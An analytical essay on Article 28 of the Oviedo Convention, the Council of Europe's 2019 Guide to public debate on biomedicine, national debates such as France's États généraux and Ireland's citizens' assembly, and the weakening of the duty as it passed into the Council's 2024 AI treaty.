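# Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention as a model for public deliberation on AI

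## What Article 28 and the 2019 Guide ask of states

Article 28 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), or Oviedo Convention, obliges states to see that the basic questions of biology and medicine receive public discussion, and to consult on the possible uses of new discoveries. The provision is one sentence long. In November 2019 the Council's bioethics committee adopted advice on how to hold such debates, published as the Council of Europe's *Guide to Public Debate on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2020). The Council's 2024 treaty on artificial intelligence contains a related but weaker clause, Article 19.

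The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has 46 member states (Council of Europe, 2026). Their governments act through a Committee of Ministers, members of their national parliaments sit in a Parliamentary Assembly, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. A bioethics committee of government representatives, formerly abbreviated as CDBI and then DH-BIO, and now as CDBIO, handles biomedicine.

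That committee drafted the Oviedo Convention, which takes its short name from the Spanish city where it opened for signature on 4 April 1997. The drafters put an early version out for public consultation in July 1994, according to the official commentary, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997). The treaty entered into force in December 1999. It sets out general principles and leaves the detail to additional protocols. Under these principles, patients must consent to treatment, nobody may make money from the human body as such, and nobody may alter a person's genome to change that of their descendants. According to the Council of Europe's web page *Public Debate*, the Convention is the only binding international instrument that protects human rights in biomedicine.

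### The wording of Article 28

Most of the treaty protects individuals, but the explanatory report justifies public debate on the ground that a person also belongs to a society with shared ethical principles. The report concludes that developments in medicine need to be "recognised and endorsed by the community" when choices about their application arise. Article 28 itself requires a state to secure a discussion but not to win approval. A majority also may not simply overrule the patient, because Article 2 places the interests of the human being above the sole interest of society or science.

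Under Article 28, parties "shall see to it" that public discussion takes place. A government need not run the debate itself. It has presumably met its duty if universities, broadcasters or an ethics council hold one, but it is responsible if nobody does.

Article 28 calls for public discussion of "the fundamental questions raised by the developments of biology and medicine". Neither the treaty nor the commentary defines "fundamental" or specifies who decides which questions qualify. Heritable genome editing surely qualifies and the approval of one more blood-pressure drug surely does not, but many cases in between are unclear. The drafters did limit the treaty to human biology and medicine, leaving out animals and plants except where they bear on these.

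Article 28 requires "appropriate public discussion", and the word "appropriate" gives states most of their freedom. According to the explanatory report, it "leaves the Parties free to select the most suitable procedures". The report gives as examples ethics committees and the teaching of ethics to health professionals, teachers and the general public. An ethics committee can consist entirely of specialists, and a course in medical ethics is instruction, so a state could provide both without hearing any opinions from the public. But the same paragraph of the report says that society's views "must be ascertained as far as possible" on problems that concern its members as a whole, which neither example would achieve on its own.

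The paragraph softens the treaty's wording in another way, which should not be given too much weight. It says the article's purpose is "to prompt the Parties" to create greater awareness, and it calls discussion and consultation "recommended", where the treaty says "shall". The treaty ought to prevail, since the commentary carries a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation. The drafters also used "prompt" to describe Article 3, on fair access to health care, which they plainly regarded as a duty. In their account, it obliges states to use their best endeavours but gives no individual a right to sue. Later readers inside the Council have also read Article 28 as binding. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017) says the article "imposes" a task on the parties, and the bioethics committee calls it an obligation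 in the Guide.

Under Article 28, discussion must take place in the light of "relevant medical, social, economic, ethical and legal implications". The words "in particular" mean that the list is not exhaustive, and "relevant" means that a state can leave out an item that does not apply. Even so, a debate only about whether a technique is safe would not cover most of the list.

Article 28 ends with a separate duty, to make the "possible application" of these developments "the subject of appropriate consultation". This duty concerns what people may do with the science, while the duty to hold a discussion concerns the questions the science raises. The word "possible" implies that the consultation comes before the use. The discussion has to be public, but the consultation only has to be appropriate, so on a literal reading a ministry could consult only professional bodies and manufacturers. The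 bioethics committee reads the clause more broadly. In the Guide, it lists among the aims of Article 28 "to consult the public including target groups", so that policy makers can decide with those people's interests in view.

Article 28's wording is open, but it does exclude some conduct. A state would breach it by holding no discussion of a fundamental question, or by holding one behind closed doors, since the discussion must be public. Starting a consultation when clinics already offer the technique would also be a breach, because the consultation must concern a possible application. A state that avoids these breaches can defend almost any arrangement as "appropriate".

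### Ratification and enforcement

Article 28 binds only states that have ratified the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 parties as of 14 November 2025, including France, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and all the Nordic countries except Sweden. The newest is Armenia, which ratified in October 2025, with effect from February 2026. Some states ratified long after signing; France, for example, signed on the first day but took more than fourteen years to ratify.

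| Position in November 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine |
| Member states that never signed | Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco, United Kingdom |
| Non-members that helped to draft the treaty and never signed | Australia, Canada, Holy See, Japan, United States |

The bioethics committee writes in the Guide that Article 28 creates an obligation on "member states", but the article binds only parties to the Convention, and fifteen Council of Europe member states are not parties. Six of the eleven national debates in the Guide's appendix come from states that are not parties. The European Union could also join the Convention but has not.

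A party may enter a reservation exempting itself from a provision that conflicts with its existing law. Parties have done this for specific medical rules, such as those on children donating tissue to their parents or on choosing a child's sex. It is hard to see what national law could conflict with a duty to hold an appropriate discussion.

Whether a citizen could take a government to court for failing to hold a public debate depends on domestic law. Article 1 requires each party to give effect to the treaty in its domestic law. The drafters expected courts in many states to apply some provisions directly, chiefly those that formulate individual rights, but thought that provisions stating general principles might need legislation first. Article 28 appears to belong to the second group, since it gives no particular person an entitlement. A litigant might argue that public debate is nonetheless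 covered by Article 23, which requires parties to offer judicial protection against unlawful infringement of the treaty's "rights and principles". But the explanatory report justifies the need for fast court action by the danger of irreversible harm to a person's integrity, which is quite different from a failure to hold a debate.

Individuals cannot bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights under the Oviedo Convention. The court may consider facts that infringe the treaty only if they also violate a right in the European Convention on Human Rights, which contains no right to a public debate on medicine. In *The Oviedo Convention in the case-law of the European Court* (2019), a talk given in a personal capacity, Serghides, a judge of that court, notes that the treaty provides for no judicial body to impose sanctions for violations and that enforcement rests on each party's own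 legislation. Serghides finds it somewhat paradoxical that the court can interpret the treaty but cannot apply it.

Article 29 gives the court that power to interpret. It may give advisory opinions on legal questions about the treaty at the request of a party's government, or of the bioethics committee if a two-thirds majority of the parties' representatives agrees. National courts cannot request opinions. An early draft would have let them, but in 1995 the Strasbourg court objected that its answers might hamper it if the same dispute later arrived as a human rights complaint.

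The bioethics committee made the first request under Article 29 in December 2019, asking which "protective conditions" states must guarantee under Article 7 to people who receive psychiatric treatment without consent. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Request for an advisory opinion* (2021), declined to answer, with four judges dissenting. An opinion would not have been binding in any case. The majority held that the drafters had deliberately left the content of those conditions to the parties, so the court could not specify it further by abstract interpretation without making policy. A government that asked the court for the minimum content of an "appropriate public discussion" would probably get the same reply, because the drafters expressly described "appropriate" as leaving the choice to states. The parallel is imperfect, because the court was also protecting its large body of case-law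 on psychiatric detention, and it has no comparable case-law on public debate.

That leaves reporting under Article 30, which allows the Secretary General of the Council of Europe to ask any party to explain how its internal law ensures the effective implementation of any provision. The party must answer, but the treaty does not set a regular schedule for these reports, provide for experts to assess them or penalise a poor one.

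States could make the duty more precise by protocol, but their existing protocols cover cloning, transplantation, research and genetic testing, not public debate. The latest attempt at a protocol, on involuntary psychiatric measures, was in drafting for more than a decade before the Parliamentary Assembly unanimously rejected it in January 2026 (Heuwing, 2026, *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*). That draft conflicted directly with the United Nations treaty on disability rights. A protocol on public debate would not face this obstacle, so the episode mainly shows how slowly protocols are drafted.

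Article 28 may matter more when states want to change the treaty. In its 2017 report on genetic technologies, the Parliamentary Assembly argued that the amendment procedure in Article 32 "should be read in conjunction with Article 28". On that reading, governments that wanted to lift the ban on heritable changes to the human genome would first have to hold a public debate. Under Article 32 itself, an amendment goes through the bioethics committee and the Committee of Ministers and then to the parties for ratification, with no public debate required. The link between the two articles is the Assembly's interpretation, but it is a natural one, since a question that requires amending the treaty is hard to describe as anything but fundamental.

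### Why the Guide's authors want debate

Twenty years after the treaty, the bioethics committee wrote the Guide to address how to put Article 28 into practice, which the drafters had left open. The Guide is meant for officials, public authorities, national ethics committees and educational institutions. It is not binding, and it includes the usual notice that its opinions do not necessarily reflect the Council's official policy. The Parliamentary Assembly endorsed it politically in September 2020 by adopting a report on public dialogue about science that promotes the Guide.

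The committee uses "public debate" to mean exchanges in the public sphere through which people "identify, explore and resolve their different interests" in matters that may affect them all. The process is open-ended and is not expected to produce agreement. The first argument for it is that specialists can judge whether a technology is safe, useful or affordable, but have no special standing to decide whether a risk is morally acceptable or who should have the power to accept it.

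The committee adds that some features of biomedicine make delay harmful. Techniques develop faster than legislators can assess them, so the law falls behind. Some products fall into gaps between existing rules. For example, companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers give people information about their health outside the health system and without proper counselling. Risks are uncertain and tend to appear later than benefits, often only through practical experience, when it may be too late to change direction.

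Norms also shift, sometimes without anyone having chosen the change. The Guide gives the example of prenatal diagnosis. Once screening became routine and abortion simpler, births of children with Down's syndrome fell sharply in some societies, which changed what pregnant women expect and raised the risk of marginalisation for people with the condition. No regulator approving a test would have been asked to consider that outcome. The committee also worries that merging large data sets can make it possible to re-identify patients. It is concerned about online discussion among like-minded people too, and sees organised debate as a counterweight.

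### The procedure in the Guide

The advice follows the order in which an organiser would need it. It begins with why to hold a debate, what its aims should be, whom to involve and when to hold it.

The reasons for holding a public debate may be ethical (people whom a development affects should have a say in it), practical (better-informed decisions) or political (legitimacy for a controversial step). The committee warns against "box-ticking", which can breed distrust, but its own advice on legitimacy risks encouraging this. It suggests that when policy makers propose to introduce a contested technology, a debate can inform people, test acceptability and "where appropriate, prepare the way for implementation". It later insists that participants should not feel that the decision has already been made, and an organiser can follow both pieces of advice only if the proposal can still be rejected.

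Public debate can aim to inform people, find out what worries them, gather evidence of their views, or involve them in the decision. These aims call for different methods. Analysis of social media, for instance, is cheap but shows little about how well informed an opinion is or why someone holds it.

The Guide notes that there is no single public. A representative sample indicates the range of opinion and can expose distortions caused by heavy lobbying, but minority views are easily lost in it. The committee therefore allows organisers to deliberately over-represent disadvantaged groups, and it cautions against treating a patients' association as the voice of all patients. Referendums may be informative but are no substitute for debate. The committee would like debate to be continuous. It distinguishes early debate, while research can still change course, from debate on a particular bill,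 where organisers should avoid times when participants will merely repeat party positions.

The Guide's advice on design starts with money and time. An organiser with few resources should narrow the objectives and avoid claiming too much for the result. The committee is suspicious of urgency, since the pressure often comes from a wish for economic or reputational advantage, and a hasty decision may only postpone a more divisive argument. Participants should help frame the questions and may choose the experts they hear, so the organiser gives up some control. Access includes interpreters, childcare, wheelchair ramps and hearing loops, but also involves less visible barriers. People with little schooling, for example, may stay away from a seminar in a university building. Someone independent of both the sponsor and the managers could oversee the whole exercise.

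For the conduct of the debate the Guide has four principles:

- Fairness: a skilled and impartial facilitator makes sure that unorthodox views get a hearing.
- Privacy: people with something to lose can speak through trusted intermediaries, in writing, or under a rule that nobody may reveal who said what.
- Declared interests: organisers, experts and participants disclose what they stand to gain. An interest is a reason to take part, but it should not bring privileged influence.
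- Candour: experts state what they do not know and keep their personal opinions to themselves. Where impartiality is unlikely, participants should hear experts who disagree, or see them cross-examined.

The follow-up is the most demanding part because it affects how governments make decisions. Before the debate starts, the organiser should explain what is open for discussion, what is not and why, and how much influence the outcome will have. Afterwards, those responsible should publish their conclusions and explain how they took people's views into account in later decisions. A government that followed this advice would not have to comply with the outcome, but it could not shelve a report without explanation. An independent evaluator, ideally in place from the planning stage, should judge the exercise against criteria fixed in advance and publish the findings. Because one event achieves little,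 a standing institution such as a national ethics committee should have permanent responsibility for this work, with adequate funds and political backing.

### What the Guide leaves out

The committee states that the Guide is "not intended to be a manual". It typically writes that "consideration should be given" to a measure, and it says that independent oversight "could be desirable". The Guide sets no minimum standard for the number of participants, the length of a debate, or what every debate must include. Its examples include both a website for petitions and a citizens' assembly that sits for months.

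The 2019 Guide also does not specify what should trigger a debate. It comes closest when it says that debate is likely to be "morally and, in some domains, legally required" where a development touches human rights or challenges social norms, but it does not name those domains. It sets no deadline for opening a debate after a new technique appears, or for the public account that should follow the debate.

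This restraint is defensible because Article 28 leaves the choice of procedure to each party, and a committee of officials has no power to take that choice away. Countries also differ in their institutions and budgets, and a fixed checklist would encourage the box-ticking that the committee fears. But critics can find very little in the Guide to hold a government to. A ministry could hold a one-day seminar on genome editing, publish its response five years later, and claim with some justification that it had considered every point in the Guide.

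## How far states have held such debates on biomedicine

The eleven national debates in the appendix to the Guide vary widely, as the wording of Article 28 allows. One led to a constitutional referendum, while another consisted mainly of lessons in schools. The Council of Europe seems to have taken most of the accounts from the organisers; the Belarusian entry, for instance, mentions "our slogan". The attendance figures are probably reliable, but organisers have an interest in reporting that their debates had influence.

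### France's national consultations

France first consulted the public on bioethics in 2009, and a law of 2011 made such consultations compulsory. They are run by CCNE, the national ethics committee, an independent public body of about forty members that includes doctors, philosophers, lawyers and members of parliament. According to CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026), it must hold a consultation, called the États généraux de la bioéthique, before any revision of the bioethics law, or every five years if no revision is in prospect. CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026) describes this as France's "singular choice" not to let experts alone decide what medicine may do. In practice, the gaps have been longer than five years. The first round under the 2011 law did not open until January 2018 and the next took place in 2026, although parliament was revising the law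 for part of the time between them.

The 2018 round lasted until the end of April. Regional ethics forums held 271 meetings, which 21,000 people attended, and CCNE held 154 hearings with associations, scientific institutions and religious and philosophical organisations. On a website, 29,032 people left 64,985 contributions. CCNE had chosen nine themes, seven of them scientific, such as embryo research and health data. It added the other two, assisted reproduction and end-of-life care, because they mattered to the public, although they did not follow from the law. These two themes drew 69% of the contributions, leaving about 20,000 for the seven scientific ones, and the organisers noted "scant discussion on several major subjects". An open invitation evidently attracts people to the controversies they already know, whereas Article 28 is about questions that new developments raise.

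Campaigners made the imbalance worse. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, regretted how little the consultation had reached rural France and the suburbs. He also acknowledged that there had been enough activists to monopolise discussion of some themes, including procreation. The newspaper reported that activists at certain meetings kept repeating the arguments of La Manif pour tous, a conservative movement on family questions, and that a CCNE member complained of an ideological blockage. CCNE concluded that the consultation did not truly represent public opinion.

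As a partial remedy, CCNE had set up a citizens' committee of 22 people representative of French society, who trained over four weekends, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. CCNE kept the dates and venues of its meetings secret to protect its members from pressure. Louis Schweitzer, a former head of the French anti-discrimination authority, served as mediator for the process, Delfraissy told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

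Two thirds of the members of CCNE's own panel thought the existing end-of-life law hypocritical and unsuitable, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, and wanted to allow assisted suicide and euthanasia for patients with incurable illnesses. CCNE opposed a new end-of-life law in its September 2018 recommendations, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE dit oui à la PMA et aux diagnostics prénataux* (2018). It recommended access to assisted reproduction for female couples and single women, but Le Quotidien du Médecin pointed out that this broadly repeated an earlier opinion. There is little sign, then, that participants changed CCNE's position on either of the subjects they discussed most. Two legal scholars, Bourdaire-Mignot and Gründler (2018), nevertheless write in *La bioéthique de demain* that the recommendations drew on the exchanges of the preceding months. Both may be true, since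 CCNE could have taken arguments from the debate without changing its conclusions.

The government introduced a bill in July 2019, and in the same month a joint parliamentary office for science and technology examined an evaluation of CCNE's report on the debate, which the public health code requires (Assemblée nationale, 2019). The bill became law on 2 August 2021, more than three years after the consultation closed. It opened assisted reproduction to female couples and single women and allowed women to freeze their eggs without a medical reason. CCNE had recommended both changes in its opinion after the consultation, but it already favoured the reform of assisted reproduction beforehand, so the consultation may have helped prepare the public for that reform without causing it.

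Other concerns from 2018 got less attention. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 93* (2026), the conservative deputy Thibault Bazin complained that the 2021 law hardly addressed predictive medicine, although participants had shown growing concern about it. The citizens' committee had asked for a revision every five years, but the law set a maximum interval of seven. In June 2026, parliament was still examining a separate bill on the end of life. CCNE left the subject out of its 2026 consultation because, Delfraissy told the deputies, citizens had already debated it and the matter was now for parliament.

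| | 2018 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Themes | 9 | 10 |
| Public events | 271 | 330 |
| People attending | 21,000 | about 20,000 |
| Hearings | 154 | 118 |
| Online contributions | 64,985 | several hundred |
| Citizens' committee | 22 members, four weekends | 30 members, three sessions of three days |

Attendance at events held up in 2026, but online contributions fell sharply. The omission of end of life as a topic probably explains part of the fall, but it cannot explain all of it, because procreation was again on the list. CCNE tried other channels, including 21 weeks of polls on a mobile app, and again warned that participants did not represent the population. The new citizens' committee, drawn by lot, answered two questions: whether France should allow free access to genetic tests, and how far doctors should go in treating patients. CESE, an advisory assembly, organised the committee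 with CCNE and describes its work in *Synthèse Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026).

The consensus that CCNE reported in July 2026 was so general that almost any law could be said to satisfy it. Participants agreed, for example, that scientific progress should serve people, but they did not agree on more specific choices, such as whether to permit genetic tests for couples before conception. CCNE has since given its own conclusions in Opinion 153, which CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* presents as a "compass" for the next bioethics law. Parliament must re-examine the present law by August 2028, so any legal effect of the latest round is still to come. Delfraissy told the deputies that he had changed his mind about having a bioethics law every seven years. He now defends the system because it gives parliament the views of citizens, experts and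 CCNE on questions that involve several fields.

### Ireland, Denmark and Germany

Ireland's debate had a much more direct route into law. The Eighth Amendment to its constitution prohibited abortion, and in May 2016 the incoming government committed to putting the question to a citizens' assembly. The assembly had 99 randomly selected members, broadly representative of the population, and a government-appointed chairperson. It met for five weekends between October 2016 and April 2017. Politicians took no part. The government defined the assembly's task, but members could choose which experts to hear, and they questioned legal and medical witnesses.

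The assembly's recommendations went to a committee of both houses of parliament, which in December 2017 called for a referendum. The Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so the public had the final say on any reform. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters supported removing the amendment.

It is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed to that result. The government was already under pressure from several court cases and from the death of a woman who developed sepsis after being refused an abortion during a miscarriage. The referendum campaigns also took place largely outside party structures. The Guide's more modest claim, that the parliamentary committee adopted the assembly's inquisitive tone, is easier to believe. The assembly also gave politicians time. According to the Guide, decision-making was deliberately slow to allow debate among the public and within the parties.

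Denmark held a one-day public discussion on the future of healthcare on 1 November 2008. About 800 people, selected to reflect the population, met in groups of roughly 200 in four regions. The association of Danish regions commissioned the event, and the Danish Board of Technology, which specialises in public participation, helped to run it. Participants received information a week beforehand. On the day they watched short videos, talked at tables of eight and voted electronically on three to five questions after each session. All four meetings used the same programme, so the organisers could combine the votes.

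As the organisers had planned, politicians, officials, experts and interest groups met for 24 hours in January 2009 to turn the results into policy. One issue was a tax refund for private health insurance. The refund was expensive for the health system, but politicians had been afraid to abolish it. About 80% of participants had backed either a fully public system or private insurance without the refund. The Guide reports that the refund was abolished "shortly after" the January meeting and that this saved far more money than Denmark had ever spent on public engagement.

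That claim deserves some caution, because the Guide gives no date for the abolition and its only source for the causal link is the organiser, who says the change would "probably not have happened" without the citizens' clear statement. Even on this account, politicians had already considered the measure, and the meetings reassured them about it. The debate is better evidence that deliberation produces different answers from polls. Most participants accepted that patients should share responsibility for their treatment by adopting a suitable lifestyle, although patient organisations opposed the idea and polls usually showed support for an unconditional right to treatment. The state later stopped funding the Board of Technology, which now depends on commissions.

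Germany's project concerned genome editing, the precise alteration of DNA with tools such as CRISPR-Cas9. Wissenschaft im Dialog, a science communication organisation, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, held sixteen events between autumn 2017 and spring 2019 with funding from the federal research ministry. At five events, two experts introduced the topic and then joined an audience whose members changed seats to show their opinions. At three others, participants played through the case of a cancer patient unsure whether to try a new gene therapy. The project also produced a classroom game about modifying mosquitoes to control malaria and held training seminars for journalists.

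The organisers concluded that such events mostly reach "committed and interested people" and that it is hard to bring together a representative sample. They reported no effect on law, but the project was never connected to a pending decision, because it aimed to inform people and encourage them to form opinions.

Of the four cases, the German project's subject was nonetheless the closest to the text of Article 28. Genome editing was a recent development whose possible applications still lay ahead, whereas the Irish voted on abortion and the Danes on how to pay for healthcare, neither of which arose from a new discovery. Those questions were also well suited to a vote, because the options were familiar and a decision-maker was waiting for an answer. The evidence that public debate changes law is therefore strongest for old disputes. There is much less evidence for new technologies, only sixteen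 German events that were not tied to a decision and the scientific themes in France, which attracted relatively few contributions.

### Weaker examples in the appendix

Portugal's national ethics council held fourteen debates on the end of life, open to everyone, in twelve cities in 2017. It published a book of the arguments, which soon sold out. Early in 2018, parliament rejected a proposal to change the law. Public debate may legitimately end with the law unchanged, so this does not make the debates a failure. But the Guide does not report which way the participants leaned, so we cannot tell whether parliament followed or overruled them.

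The main event in Belarus was a conference in March 2019 on the rights of patients and medical professionals, which the health ministry hosted with a medical academy and a law firm. Beforehand, the organisers surveyed doctors and medical lawyers to find out what to discuss. Patient organisations took part, and there was some media coverage. The government credits the process with new sections in several health laws, which the national assembly adopted that summer. But a free public lecture took place only in July 2019, when the laws were nearly finished or already adopted.

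Poland's entry is the weakest fit, because the Guide does not mention any biomedical question in the lessons it describes. Since 2015 an association of lawyers has sent volunteers into schools to teach constitutional law, and by the Guide's count about 2,300 lawyers have reached 170,000 pupils. The bioethics committee may have included Poland because it had few examples to choose from or because it wanted a broad spread of countries.

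### Whether Article 28 caused the debates

According to the Council of Europe's treaty chart of May 2019, five of the eleven states were parties to the Oviedo Convention, and all five were already bound by Article 28 when they held their debates.

| State and debate | Position under the Oviedo Convention at the time | Reported effect on law |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, patients' rights, 2018–2019 | Not a party, nor a Council of Europe member | New sections in health laws |
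| Cyprus, ageing, 2018 | Bound since 2002 | Revision of rules on nursing homes begun |
| Denmark, healthcare, 2008 | Bound since 1999 | Tax refund abolished, according to the organiser |
| Finland, citizens' initiatives, from 2012 | Bound since 2010 | Equal marriage law; inquiry into euthanasia |
| France, bioethics, 2018 | Bound since 2012 | Bioethics law of 2021 |
| Germany, genome editing, 2017–2019 | Never signed | None |
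| Ireland, abortion, 2016–2018 | Never signed | Constitutional ban removed |
| Poland, constitutional lessons, 2018 | Signed in 1999, not ratified | None |
| Portugal, end of life, 2017 | Bound since 2001 | None |
| Russia, organ donation, 2016 | Never signed | Bill stopped before it reached parliament |
| United Kingdom, drugs and brain science, 2007 | Never signed | None; new money for addiction research |

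Article 28 does not appear to be the main reason for holding debates. Parties to the Convention made up about three fifths of member states in 2019 (29 of 47), but they supplied only half of the ten member-state examples in the list that the Council's own committee compiled to illustrate the article. None of the list's eleven entries mentions Article 28 as the reason for a debate. The reasons given are domestic, such as a funding gap in Denmark and a government programme in Ireland. Only the entry for Belarus mentions help from the Council's work, a draft of the Guide that the organisers used.

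France is bound by the Convention and has a statutory duty to consult, so it looks like the best candidate for an effect of Article 28, though the timing makes the link doubtful. France held its first consultation in 2009 and passed its 2011 law before the Convention entered into force there in April 2012. But it had signed the Convention in 1997 and ratified it in 2011, so the treaty may still have influenced the people who drafted the law.

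The count cannot prove that Article 28 has no effect. The committee chose the examples to illustrate different methods, and eleven cases are too few for a statistical comparison. A treaty duty may also have less visible effects, such as helping an ethics council defend its budget. But the cases do show that states can hold serious debates without the duty, and that a party can satisfy it with something modest. A proper test would compare parties with similar non-parties before and after ratification.

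### Follow-up by the Council of Europe

Since adopting the Guide, the Council of Europe has mostly promoted it. The Parliamentary Assembly's September 2020 report on public dialogue endorsed the Guide and added recommendations. According to the Council's summary, the Assembly wanted public authorities to involve citizens more widely in decisions on science and technology, and parliaments to make more use of public debate. It also argued that technological foresight should not be left to researchers and industry alone. Governments and parliaments face no sanction for ignoring these recommendations.

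The bioethics committee's action plan for 2020–2025 also covered public dialogue. The Council of Europe's *Governance of technologies* lists the Guide in ten languages, including the organisation's two official languages, English and French. The translations are meant to encourage debate where it is less developed. They include Armenian, Georgian and Russian but not Turkish, Greek or any Nordic language, although Türkiye, Greece and four Nordic countries are parties to the Convention. The Council of Europe also worked on the lessons of Covid-19 for public debate and held a workshop on public dialogue about genomic medicine. The workshop's rapporteur, Mark Bale, reported in April 2023.

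These activities can help a government that already wants to consult its citizens, but they do not show whether other governments have done so. There appears to be no published survey of compliance with Article 28. The nearest substitute is the appendix to the Guide, which covers only five of the 29 states bound by the Convention in 2019. The other 24 may have held no debates, or may have held some that the committee did not include.

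## How Article 28 was carried over into the AI treaty

In September 2019, two months before the bioethics committee adopted the Guide, the Council of Europe set up another committee to explore a treaty on AI. Article 28 had been in force for almost twenty years and was a natural precedent for a duty to debate a new technology. An academic lawyer proposed extending it to AI in 2020, and the new committee recommended the same in 2021. The article that states agreed in May 2024 is recognisably based on Article 28 but requires less of them.

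### Mantelero's proposal

The academic, Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin, argued in *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework* (2020) that rules for AI should build on existing human rights treaties. Companies and public bodies were then producing a lot of ethical principles for AI, and he thought many of these confused ethics with rights or simply renamed existing rights.

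Mantelero's method has four steps. He maps the binding treaties in a field and the non-binding guidance on applying them, extracts their guiding principles, and adapts each principle to what AI changes. He then compares the fields and keeps what they share as a common core for AI law. He starts from fields such as health or justice rather than abstract rights such as privacy, because a field's treaties already show how a right works there and because this makes new rules less likely to duplicate old ones. He tried the method on only two fields, data protection and health care, and called his conclusions provisional.

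In health care, his main source was the Oviedo Convention. He thought AI did not require changes to its specific safeguards, such as those on the human genome, and that its value for AI law lay in general principles that could apply well outside medicine. He listed nine principles from biomedicine, including non-discrimination, fair access, professional standards and public debate.

A single sentence covers public debate, with a footnote to Article 28. It provides that fundamental questions raised by AI development should face "proper public scrutiny" of their social, economic, ethical and legal implications, and that their application should be subject to consultation. Most of the wording comes from Article 28, with AI in place of biology and medicine. Mantelero dropped the medical implications and changed "discussion" to "scrutiny", which suggests a more critical process. He also left out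 "possible" before "application", which is the clearest sign in Article 28 that consultation should come before use.

The third step of Mantelero's method is adaptation, and he writes that treaty principles cannot apply to AI in their current form, but he does not explain how a debate on AI should differ from one on genetics. The data protection half of the chapter is more detailed. It calls for procedures that give a voice to society at large, including minorities, and for risk assessments in which the people affected take part. Mantelero would allow governments to make exceptions in the public interest. In policing, intelligence and security, where public oversight is limited, he writes that they should report regularly on their use of AI.

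Mantelero's concluding table pairs this principle with public debate as common ground between the two fields. This is some evidence that public debate is not unique to medical law. But the two fields may be less independent than they look, because in 2019 Mantelero had written a report on AI for the committee attached to the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, and that committee's guidelines on AI are among his main sources for the principle.

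### The Council of Europe's own proposal

CAHAI, the Council of Europe committee set up in 2019, reached the same idea in its final paper, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021). It thought a treaty could usefully call on parties "to promote evidence-based public deliberations" on AI, and suggested drawing on Article 28 for the wording. CAHAI did not cite Mantelero, but its members could easily have known his proposal, since his chapter had appeared a year earlier and he had already advised another Council committee.

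CAHAI's reasons were more modest than those behind Article 28. It wanted to involve a range of stakeholders and raise awareness of AI's impact, whereas the drafters of the Oviedo Convention thought the community should recognise and endorse new developments. A government can raise awareness without asking anybody's opinion. "Promote" is also much weaker than "see to it", so CAHAI was already proposing a less demanding obligation than Article 28 on the same subject.

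### From the first draft to the final article

The Committee of Ministers took note of CAHAI's paper and instructed a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, to draft the treaty. The European Union and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

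The negotiators began from the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written by the committee's chair. The provision on public debate kept the same wording in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January. The wording changed in the July *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and again in the December *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Council of Europe ministers adopted the final text on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

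| Text | Duty | Questions | Form of debate | Implications | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28, 1997 | "shall see to it" | Fundamental; raised by developments of biology and medicine | "Appropriate" public discussion; separate "appropriate consultation" on possible application | Medical, social, economic, ethical, legal | No duty |
| June 2022 (Article 5) and January 2023 (Article 18) | "shall strive to ensure" | Fundamental; raised by design, development and application of AI | "Appropriate" public discussion and multi-stakeholder consultation | Social, economic, ethical, legal | No duty |
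| July 2023 (Article 19) | "shall strive to ensure" | Fundamental; now also use and decommissioning | Unchanged | Environmental added | No duty |
| December 2023 (Article 20) | "shall strive to ensure" | Important; raised by activities within the lifecycle of AI | Public discussion and multi-stakeholder consultation, "as appropriate" | Unchanged | Duty to consider them, in brackets |
| May 2024 (Article 19) | "shall seek to ensure" | Important; raised "in relation to" AI | "Duly considered" through both, "as appropriate" | "Other relevant" added | No duty |

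The largest loss is in the first row of changes. If no discussion happens, a state that only had to strive to ensure one can answer that it tried, while a state that had to see to it that one happened has failed. This weaker wording was in the chair's draft before states negotiated the text, so it did not result from their bargaining. In Article 5 of the June 2022 draft, which lists ten duties, the chair used softer verbs only for public debate and digital literacy. The other eight duties require parties to "ensure" something, such as privacy or equality.

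The final change from "strive" to "seek" probably makes little legal difference, although "strive" suggests more effort. The contrast with "ensure" does matter, because the drafters evidently used "ensure" and "seek to ensure" for duties of different strength. Under Article 15 of the adopted treaty, parties "shall ensure" that people have procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects their human rights, but "shall seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

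The chair's draft also merged the two duties in Article 28 into one. One advantage is that consultation must now involve several kinds of stakeholder, not just professional bodies. But the merger dropped the words "possible application", and nothing in the AI article implies that people should be able to give their views before a system comes into use.

The July 2023 version changed less. It added environmental implications, which would cover matters such as the electricity that data centres consume, and "decommissioning", which extended the debate to the end of a system's life. Both additions were still the chair's proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed.

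The December 2023 draft, which records the outcome of the committee's second reading, replaces "fundamental" with "important". This widens the duty, at least on paper. Whether a city should use AI to allocate school places is an important question for its residents, but few people would call it fundamental. However, the new word is a weaker signal that governments should discuss basic choices, such as whether to allow a kind of AI at all.

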